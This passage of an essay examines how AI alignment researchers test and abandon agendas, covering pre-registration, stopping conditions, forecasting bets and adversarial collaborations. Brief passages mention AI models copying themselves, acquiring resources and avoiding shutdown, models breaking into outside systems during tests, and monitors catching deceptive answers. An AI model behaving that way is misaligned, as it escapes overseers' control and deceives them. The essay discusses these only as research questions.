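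The evidence for Turner's prediction is weaker than that suggests. Between its first report and the paper, the team did a more careful analysis that found strong evidence for two other distances but only weak evidence for this one. However, Mini and colleagues found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen other networks. The team had also expected the mouse to be less likely to go for the cheese when its decision point was far from the corner. The first analysis found the opposite, and the later one suggested that this result was a statistical artefact.

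Readers had also estimated the chance that, by editing at most 0.01% of the network's activations, the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes. Five gave answers between 1% and 40%. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they set one activation in one of these channels to a high value, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze. The layer has 32,768 activations, so this edit changed about 0.003% of them.

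But the edit worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right, and some places were out of reach. The question did not define "easily" or "a range", so it is unclear whether the readers who gave low probabilities were wrong. The edit was the project's most striking result. Turner had a hunch that it would work, but in his excitement he tried it before recording a prediction.

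In another edit, the team recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze, and subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of choosing the path to the cheese fell from 81% to 3%. Early in the project, Turner had given a 60% chance that edits like this could quickly change a language model's values. He cut this to 35% when several similar edits failed on the maze network, and raised it to 65% five days later after further results. The team then applied the idea of using activation differences to the language model GPT-2-XL, for example by adding the difference between its activations for "Love" and "Hate" to make its text more affectionate.

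The team changed what it worked on to follow up an edit that had worked on the first attempt. The questions for readers had little to do with this change. Turner's confidence, which he recorded as probabilities, fell to 35% and later recovered. The work continued despite the fall, and he had not named a probability at which it would stop.

One commenter asked whether the team had also written down what it expected to see if a particular assumption held and if it failed. Without such predictions, the commenter pointed out, people can explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumptions they are most attached to. Turner's post did not say what would follow for shard theory if the network turned out to have a single goal. A supporter could have replied that a small maze network was too simple to develop several goals.

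### Odds on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether AI will transform the world gradually or abruptly. In late 2021 they looked for something they could bet on that would resolve within a few years, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms:

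- The event was an AI, built before that year's contest, winning a gold medal at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 under the contest's time limits.
- Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.
- Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem under the same conditions. This usually meant problem 6, with problem 3 replacing it for certain combinations of topics.

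The winner would gain "epistemic credit" rather than money, and the amount would depend on the ratio of the two probabilities for whatever happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano later agreed with a commenter that readers should probably update less than this, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

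He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would update somewhat less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, and not at all for a silver or bronze.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's IMO problems. According to the announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It scored 35 out of 42 points, solving every problem except problem 6, so the result did not contradict Christiano's separate prediction about the hardest problem.

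Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved yes with Christiano's confirmation, which meant that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

Christiano had explained in advance why the bet would settle little. It mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in the area, so a sudden success would not show that progress is also sudden where many companies compete. They had looked for questions that bore on these issues but found none on which they clearly disagreed.

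Some of the alternative bets were almost impossible to settle. One was on whether the world economy would double in a span of four years or less before the world ended. Christiano thought this fairly likely and was happy to bet on it, but he noted that if Yudkowsky was right, he could collect only shortly before the end.

Other readers worried that a program could win gold for uninteresting reasons. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition pointed out that equation solvers could already handle most of the geometry, and that in a lucky year the other problems might suit a machine too. This did not happen, because OpenAI's model was a language model that reasoned in words. But when the market resolved, one commenter admitted to having lost track of what the original disagreement was.

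There is little reason to think that the result changed either man's plans. Christiano had said which of his beliefs would change, but not what he would do differently as a result. MIRI had already turned to policy and communications two years before the medal. When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, he described its prospects in terms of whether neural networks have explanations that researchers can find. The Olympiad has no obvious bearing on that question. A large change in his forecast could still have made him more willing to work on plans that produce results quickly, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had said beforehand that it would.

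### Pre-registration in psychology

The best evidence that registering a study in advance makes a difference comes from registered reports, which are papers a journal agrees to publish after reviewing the study's plan, before anyone has collected the data. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

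Some of this gap arises because researchers often use registered reports to repeat studies they doubt. But among the registered reports that tested new ideas, the share was still only 50%. Psychologists are very unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so the ordinary papers must leave out many failures.

Researchers who register a plan without this guarantee from a journal seem to gain less. *Preregistration in Practice* (Van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not. The pre-registered studies tended to have larger samples but reported positive results about as often.

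One likely reason is that authors do not always follow their plans. Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. A departure can be sensible, such as when the planned analysis turns out not to suit the data, but if it is not disclosed, readers who trust the badge will not know about it.

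Turner promised to publish whatever he found, much as a journal that accepts a registered report commits to publishing it regardless of the results. He had no editor to hold him to the promise, but he made it publicly, in the same post that asked readers for their predictions. Readers who gave predictions would probably ask how they had done.

### Stopping conditions

Even a perfect registered report commits researchers only to running a test and publishing the result. This makes a failure harder to hide, but they might still publish it in full and continue with the agenda. They could have good reasons, since the test may have been poor or every other agenda they could work on may look worse. They may also have salaries, students and reputations that depend on continuing.

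A stopping condition names a result, a date, and what the team will do if it has not achieved the result by then. ARC, for instance, could announce that it will move half the team to other work if no single method explains at least two of the small networks in its AlgZoo collection by the end of 2027. Anyone could then check whether ARC had followed through.

No alignment agenda appears to have published a condition that specifies a trigger, a deadline and a consequence, though several researchers have supplied one or two of these. At ARC, Christiano's early plan to move towards experiments had a vague trigger and no date, Winer's red flag had no deadline or consequence, and Christiano later gave a period of 6 to 12 months without defining failure. DeepMind's interpretability team suggested a two-week check that is close to a stopping rule, but it applies only to single projects.

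A team can end a research programme without first publishing a condition for stopping, as MIRI's leaders did with their undisclosed programme. But outsiders could not tell whether MIRI had stopped promptly or two years late.

Teams have understandable reasons not to publish such conditions. Staff and donors may start to leave as the date approaches, even if the work is going reasonably well. A fixed rule can also end a good agenda after a run of bad luck, much as Zollman thinks medical researchers gave up too early on the bacterial explanation of ulcers. To reduce this risk, a team could promise to hold a public review on the date instead of stopping automatically, and to explain in the review any decision to continue. A funder could help enforce the promise by requiring the team to meet the condition before it receives the last year of a grant, though the team would then have a reason to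 choose a condition it was sure to meet.

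## Adversarial collaboration

A team that writes its own stopping condition may well choose a test it expects to pass. In an adversarial collaboration, someone who expects the team to fail helps choose the test. Both sides also agree beforehand what each possible result would mean, which should make it harder for the losing side to dismiss the test afterwards.

### Kahneman's procedure

In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Daniel Kahneman (2022) traced the idea to a disagreement with his wife and fellow psychologist, Anne Treisman. About 40 years earlier, they had been studying a visual effect together but disagreed about the role of attention in it. Kahneman would design an experiment that he thought Treisman's theory could not explain, and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict it. He would get that result, but within minutes she would find a plausible reason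 why it fitted her theory after all. When she eventually designed a test of his view and he lost, he did the same.

Kahneman's hardest collaboration was with Ralph Hertwig, over a mistake people make about probability. People who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda often say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the mistake would largely disappear if experimenters asked how many of 100 such women fitted each description, and Kahneman doubted it. Both wanted to win and they did not entirely trust each other, so they asked another psychologist, Barbara Mellers, to arbitrate.

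The three published a protocol based on what had gone wrong. With what Kahneman has said about the method since, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The two sides agree on an experiment that both accept as a fair test.
2. Each side records its predictions before anyone collects the data.
3. A neutral arbiter keeps a record of what everyone agreed. In some projects the arbiter also runs the experiment.
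4. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another experiment once it has seen the result.
5. They publish the results together. If they still disagree about the interpretation, they can write it up "in two voices", as Kahneman put it in an interview.

The fourth step gives the loser a way to avoid conceding, because Kahneman had learned from the experiments with Treisman that the loser would find one anyway. Under the protocol, a loser who offers a new explanation has to propose a way of testing it.

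### Whether participants change their minds

Kahneman came to think that people hardly ever change their minds about anything that matters to them. He attributed his and Treisman's behaviour to the direction in which people reason. Before an experiment, a theorist reasons forward from the theory to its predictions. To see how the theory could survive a bad result, they would have to think of an extra assumption that nobody has needed yet, and it is easier to concede for now that the result would count against the theory. After the experiment, they know exactly what they have to explain and can work backwards to the assumption. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". He expected participants to break their agreements in good faith, believing that they had misjudged the test rather than the theory.

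He included himself. He publicly retracted a chapter of one of his books after other researchers failed to reproduce studies it relied on, but he could not name any important opinion about how the mind works that he had given up as a result.

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, two of the method's main advocates, run a project that helps scholars who disagree set up joint studies. Clark (2022) takes about as gloomy a view of scientists as Kahneman did. Scientists' theories and politics affect how they judge each other's work, and they can choose methods that favour the conclusions they prefer. An adversary can object to a biased measure in time to replace it, so the method can improve an experiment even if every participant ignores the result. Kahneman also thought that most bias enters when researchers choose which experiment to run, so he and the two advocates disagree less than they might seem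 to.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) provides the best evidence on how participants see adversarial collaboration. The 29 people who responded, out of 87 contacted, had worked on 13 projects. About 34% said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only in certain circumstances.

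These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, and two of the three researchers who ran the survey promote adversarial collaboration. The answers also look rather self-serving. Five people complained that their adversary had not changed their mind enough, while nobody said that the results had favoured the other side. One arbiter suggested, more charitably, that the results usually showed both sides had been exaggerating, in which case it would have been a mistake for either side to adopt the other's view completely.

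### Three theories of working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information that people can keep in mind while they use it. Researchers disagree about what happens to this information when people do another task at the same time. Robert Logie thinks storage and processing depend on largely separate systems, so people can often do both with little loss. Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos think attention switches rapidly between the two, and memories fade while attention is on processing. Nelson Cowan thinks both draw on the same limited attention. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a lecture by Logie, describes how Cowan joined the adversarial collaboration as a third party because his theory was also incompatible with some of the existing data.

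*Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports four of the collaboration's experiments. Participants saw or heard a series of letters, checked some arithmetic, and then tried to recall the letters. They also did each task alone for comparison. In some conditions they repeated something aloud throughout, which stopped them from silently rehearsing the letters. The arithmetic consistently made memory for the letters worse, but remembering the letters had little or no effect on the arithmetic. Each theory predicted only part of this pattern.

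The collaboration continued for several years. The researchers registered their predictions and repeated each study in two laboratories at once. In *How Do Scientific Views Change?* (2020), Cowan, Belletier and colleagues described how this had affected their own views and concluded that senior researchers will not usually abandon a favoured theory for a rival one. But they all had to explain the same results, which none could dismiss as a careless opponent's work, and this pushed them towards more similar versions of their theories.

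The revisions to the three theories could be progress, or they could be exceptions added only to protect the theories from the results. Kahneman borrowed a test for this from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished theories that become more precise when challenged from those that are only adjusted to deflect the challenge. By this test, a revised theory of working memory should predict something new about the next experiment. Members of an extended collaboration can check this because they have already agreed to run another experiment.

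### Two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent adversarial collaboration concerns two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with how the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Its supporters expect the relevant activity to be mainly towards the back of the brain.

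*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 256 people viewed pictures for varying lengths of time while researchers recorded their brain activity in three ways. Supporters of both theories helped design the study and agreed in advance which results would count against their theory. Neutral laboratories collected the data.

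| Theory | A central prediction | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | The prefrontal cortex responds with a burst of activity when a picture appears, and again when it disappears | A response when the picture appeared, but generally none when it disappeared |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised for as long as the picture is visible | Activity there lasted as long as the picture did, but the synchronisation did not |

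*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on measurement in consciousness research, argues that crude instruments don't explain why the workspace result lacked a prefrontal signal when the picture disappeared. Other parts of the brain responded clearly at that moment, and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared.

The consortium did not name a winner. Its members had agreed to take unwelcome results seriously, and Lucia Melloni, a project leader, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that adversaries agree beforehand to be willing to change their minds. Kahneman predicted in 2022, before any results were public, that they would go back on this, and he seems to have been mostly right. Supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data, and supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the lasting activity at the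 back of the brain. Either theory could easily be defended with an extra assumption. For example, supporters of the workspace theory could say that viewers pay little attention to the moment a picture disappears, so the brain has no reason to broadcast it.

The project did not ease tensions in the wider field either. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that in 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. But the two camps kept working together. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, set out further tests in monkeys and mice. Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, are both co-authors.

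The Cogitate Consortium's work was slow, taking seven years from its first meeting to publication. Gavin thought the active agendas in alignment had changed completely in five years.

### Forecasters and AI safety researchers

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on the question of how dangerous AI is. An earlier tournament had found that AI specialists thought human extinction from AI much more likely than superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) did. Neither group had persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the arguments, so the institute arranged a smaller project with much more discussion. It published a long report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk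 debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of them. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a set of essays by Karnofsky and questioned outside experts. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

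The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously, a change that happened outside the project, after the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly mentioned learning something relevant, about how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

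Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists were very similar. Both knew, for example, that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to align a very capable system. Some participants still felt misunderstood, but both groups knew the other side's case well enough that hearing more of it probably would not have persuaded them.

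### The search for a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. The organisers then calculated how much each answer would change participants' views, weighted by how likely participants thought that answer was.

The best crux for reducing the groups' disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. To show how much it would help, Rosenberg and colleagues used a sceptic they called Blake and a concerned participant they called Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a difference of 22.7 percentage points.

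- If an evaluator reached this conclusion, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move. They would then be about 30 points apart.
- If no evaluator did, Yael would come down to 19.4% and they would be about 19 points apart.

Together, their forecasts implied a probability of about 78% for the second outcome. On average, they could expect to end up a little over one point closer, about 5% of the original gap. Most of that change would come from Yael becoming less worried because nothing had happened.

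For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The table shows the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe given each answer.

| Question | Concerned group, if yes / if no | Sceptics, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved? | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
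| Will an evaluator find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Will AI solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems? | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The five researchers were Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah. If most of them became much less worried, the concerned group's estimates would fall steeply, while the typical sceptic's would not change. Resolving this question is expected to push the groups further apart.

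Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers' opinions as evidence, since people whose judgment they trust would only change their minds for a good reason, but participants may have been deferring to their friends. Either explanation is a bad sign for criticism between camps. Longino thought useful criticism needs shared standards, and these participants agreed on what the arguments were but not on whose assessment of them to trust.

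Both groups did agree that AI would very likely exceed human performance at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. Their median probabilities for a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next 1,000 years were also fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive.

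With 22 people, most of the rankings of cruxes are unreliable, and it is unclear whether anyone can predict their own reactions. The concerned participants often said new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but several later lowered those estimates because of new interest in AI policy. One question asked about two AI disasters of increasing size. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. This fits Kahneman's view that people are poor at anticipating how they will respond to results they don't expect.

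### A question that has since been answered

Most of the questions remain open until 2030, but the one about mathematics appears to be settled. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both of the last two lists. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Under the study's rules, a panel decides whether prompts to an AI produced the key pieces. The panel would probably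 say yes, since Alpöge has said that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end ("Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics' forecast looks slightly better. In the previous tournament, specialists came closer than superforecasters to predicting when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists expected it in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, and it happened in 2025. Two questions are far too few to show which group forecasts AI better, but both groups underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics.

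The proof of one of the most famous problems in mathematics should hardly affect the main disagreement, which makes the problem a poor crux. By participants' own forecasts, the typical sceptic would now put the risk at 0.12%, and the typical concerned participant would be slightly less worried than if there had been no proof.

The METR question could matter more. Models have since broken into outside computer systems during tests, but this does not settle the question, because an evaluator would have to conclude that the models have all three abilities.

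### What is left when nobody converts

A collaboration can still be useful to people who had no position to defend. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* asked for one because its author, an outsider to the field, could not tell exactly where people disagreed. The institute's study answers that question quite well. A newcomer can read each side's arguments in a form the other side recognised, and learn that the groups differ mainly about timing and how far to trust theoretical arguments.

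Working with an adversary also tends to produce smaller and more accurate claims. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid thinkers than other people. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes et al., 2025) tested this idea against two rivals, that people at both political extremes are rigid and that no group is more rigid than another. The researchers agreed to measure rigidity by how little people changed their beliefs in response to evidence, and ran two pre-registered studies with 6,181 people. Conservatives and people at the extremes did update slightly less, but *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the effects were very small. Supporters of any of the three ideas could find some support in these results, but the results don't justify any of the sweeping claims. The field also now has a measure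 of rigidity that people on all sides accepted.

The audience may also act on evidence that the participants reject. Kahneman's example is research claiming that subtle cues, such as words associated with old age, could change how people behave. He had to retract it from his book. The researchers never conceded, but graduate students learned that staking a career on the subject would be unwise, and the field is now "effectively dead". That evidence came from failed replications rather than an adversarial collaboration, but the same could happen after one. In alignment, the equivalent audience would be newcomers choosing an agenda and funders deciding what to support.

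### Rival agendas

The institute's study measured disagreement about the size of a risk, not about whether any particular agenda will reduce it. Matolcsi left ARC because he thought its plan would fail, but he could still have agreed closely with his colleagues about the size of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny could also have a well-informed opinion about whether debate is a better safety method than interpretability.

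Adversarial collaborations between rival alignment agendas seem to be rare. Isch and colleagues list 17 published collaborations, mostly from psychology and economics, and none is about AI. They searched in 2022 and only included papers with new data, so they could have missed some. People in the best-known alignment disputes have used parts of the method. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on a test and recorded their predictions for their Olympiad bet, but the bet had little bearing on their real disagreement. DeepMind's interpretability team made a prediction about sparse autoencoders and tested it properly, but the team's critics didn't help design the test.

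A joint statement is a weaker form of adversarial collaboration. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. In late 2025, authors from both sides published "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed, among other things, that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret attempt to automate AI research. Policymakers can adopt the shared recommendations without deciding which forecast is right. But the two sides did not agree on a test that could show either of them to be wrong.

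The dispute over sparse autoencoders would have suited a full collaboration. Marks objected to DeepMind's test, and described one he preferred, only after the results were out. If he had helped design the study, he could have objected before anyone knew the result, and the team could have run both tests. Each side would have written down which results would lead it to spend less time on the method, and an arbiter from neither company would have kept the record. The collaboration might have taken a few extra weeks. It probably would not have reversed DeepMind's decision, which rested on many failures, but it would have left less room to argue about what the experiment tested.

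A test is harder to design when one side thinks that today's models reveal almost nothing about later ones. The two sides could test that assumption instead. They might take a monitor that works well on current models, leave it unchanged, and each predict how many deceptive answers it will catch from the next two or three generations. If its performance fell sharply each time, that would count against the optimists. If it held steady, the pessimists could still say that none of these models was capable enough to outwit its overseers. The pessimists would therefore have to say in advance how capable a model would need to be for them to accept the result, and some might answer that by then it would be too late to run the test.

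## The argument that these practices are only signalling

A sceptic could accept everything in the cases so far and still think that alignment researchers publish criticism mainly to look open-minded. Economists and sociologists have each described a way this could happen.

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked why employers might pay more for a degree even if studying for it taught nothing useful. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not how productive the applicant will be. In one of Spence's examples, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and unproductive workers 1. A unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker 1, in effort and money. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

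- A productive worker who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which beats the 1 they would earn without studying.
- An unproductive worker who studied would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they do not bother.

The degree identifies the productive workers even though it did not make them productive. It works as a signal only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone 0.5 a unit, everyone would study and employers would learn nothing from a degree.

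In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations such as schools and hospitals adopt procedures that society respects, because they would look badly run without them. If the procedures would interfere with daily work, the organisation keeps the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a hospital might set up a committee to review mistakes and publish its reports while the doctors carry on as before. This can happen without anyone lying, because the committee may work hard and everyone else may assume in good faith that somebody is acting on its reports.

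Applied to alignment, the sceptic's argument has four premises:

1. Publishing criticism of one's own work, or inviting it from others, is cheap.
2. The community rewards people who do it.
3. Research directions rarely change afterwards.
4. When a direction does change, other causes are enough to explain it.

If all four are true, self-critiques and criticism contests would look much the same even if they had no effect on research.

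### Criticism that costs nobody anything

The argument is most persuasive when made without accusing anyone of insincerity. Two essays about effective altruism, which shares funders and many people with AI alignment, show how a community could sincerely want criticism and still mostly get criticism it can ignore. Both appeared in 2022, when some effective altruists were offering at least $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement.

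In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander complained that effective altruists liked criticism too much. A careful post by one of the movement's leaders might get 25 to 50 votes on its forum, while an attack on its approach to development aid got 389. He had seen something similar in his own profession, where psychiatrists happily agree that their field is systemically racist but get offended if someone asks why they prescribe esketamine for stubborn depression instead of ordinary ketamine. The question about ketamine implies that the psychiatrist answering it may be failing patients and should learn about another drug, whereas the charge of systemic racism does not imply that any particular psychiatrist is doing anything wrong.

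Alexander's example from effective altruism was a critique of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform. It argued that the programme did much less good than the funder's other work, and that the funder had been slow to act on this. He could not have guessed the conclusion before reading it, he could name people whose reputations it would hurt, and it clearly implied that the programme should end. People replied politely but argued over its arithmetic and whether it was too hostile. However, Open Philanthropy had already ended the programme, so even this critique could not have caused that decision.

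Zvi Mowshowitz came to almost the opposite conclusion in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), which goes through the contest's rules nearly word by word. He liked the organisers' main question, how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. But the judges would also look for other virtues, such as recommending a specific and realistic action, and he thought this would put off anyone who had found a serious problem but had no solution. The judges were all insiders, and he expected them to share the movement's basic assumptions. He listed 21 of these, including utilitarianism, and thought the rules discouraged entrants from questioning them. In his view, the contest would attract superficial criticism and let people tell themselves that they had asked for the important kind. He did not think the organisers had intended this.

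One reader objected that Mowshowitz had said he strongly disagreed with many of the assumptions but had not explained why, so even an open-minded effective altruist had no argument to consider.

Alexander had expected someone to argue that organisations accept specific criticism to avoid fundamental criticism, and he wrote in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* that Mowshowitz had then published something similar. Alexander and Mowshowitz can both be right if a community welcomes criticism that is too narrow to threaten a plan and criticism that is too broad to be about any particular plan. It would then be least welcoming to a critic who says that one named team should stop. In alignment, Wentworth's complaint about most of the field was broad. Matolcsi's series on ARC was the less comfortable kind, about one team, but ARC recommended it to its readers,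 which does not fit this account.

Both essays rely on their authors' impressions. Mowshowitz later wrote that he would not bother writing his again. A reader on the forum LessWrong disagreed and called his essay, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, prophetic. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed a few months after the essay appeared. The reader pointed out that the top prizes had gone to long essays suggesting incremental changes, while the judges had passed over an entry about conflicts of interest. This is suggestive, but an essay contest would probably not have uncovered a fraud even with better rules.

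### Whether publishing criticism is cheap

Readers can't directly observe whether a team would change direction if the evidence called for it, so they have to infer this from what the team publishes. Suppose 30 out of 100 teams are willing to change. A self-critique is easy to write, so suppose 80% of willing teams and 60% of unwilling teams publish one. A binding stopping condition is much harder for an unwilling team to accept, because the team would later have to drop its agenda or break a public promise. Suppose 50% of willing teams and 10% of unwilling teams publish one.

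| What the team publishes | Willing teams that publish it (of 30) | Unwilling teams that publish it (of 70) | Chance that a team publishing it is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-critique | 24 | 42 | 24/66 = 36% |
| A binding stopping condition | 15 | 7 | 15/22 = 68% |

Willing teams are only 1.33 times as likely as unwilling ones to publish a self-critique, but five times as likely to publish a stopping condition. A reader who starts out 30% confident that a team is willing should therefore become only slightly more confident after seeing a self-critique, but much more confident after seeing a stopping condition. The percentages in this example are invented, but the ratios between them determine how much the reader's confidence should change.

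A missing self-critique is more informative than a published one. Only six of the 34 teams that publish none are willing to change, so when a team publishes none, the reader's estimate of the chance that it is willing to change should fall from 30% to 18%. In a field where nearly every team publishes self-critiques, readers learn most from the few that don't.

A signal must also take more effort for teams that are unwilling to change than for those that are willing. If a thorough self-critique took every team three months to write, readers would still learn nothing about who was willing to change, because the effort would be the same for both groups. And a stopping condition loses much of its value if teams can choose one they are sure to meet. Suppose this tempts 40% of unwilling teams to publish one. Then 28 unwilling teams and 15 willing ones would have a stopping condition, and a reader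 who saw one should be only 35% confident that the team was willing to change, about the same as after a self-critique.

The premise is right about the drawbacks that MIRI listed when it announced its secret programme in 2018, because listing them committed MIRI to almost nothing. It is much less convincing about Barnes and Christiano's post on obfuscated arguments. They explained how to defeat their own debate proposal, and anyone could have used the explanation against them. A team that planned to keep promoting debate unchanged would have had good reason not to publish it.

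### Whether the community rewards it

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested how admitting an error affects a scientist's reputation. They asked 281 published scientists to imagine that an independent laboratory had failed to reproduce a well-known finding, either their own or someone else's. In the scenario, the original scientist then wrote online either that they had probably been wrong or that they still believed in the effect. Participants rated the damage to that scientist's reputation from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning the most damage.

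When participants judged another scientist, the average damage score was 2.09 if the scientist admitted the error and 2.38 if not. Participants who imagined that the finding was their own expected more damage overall, and almost the same amount whether they admitted the error (2.85) or not (2.90). This counts against the signalling argument, because people who admit a mistake to improve their reputation must expect the admission to help, and these scientists mostly did not.

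The study had no condition in which the scientist said nothing, so it shows only that admitting an error looks better than refusing to. Many participants came through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been especially active. Some participants may have described how they thought scientists ought to be judged rather than how they would judge them.

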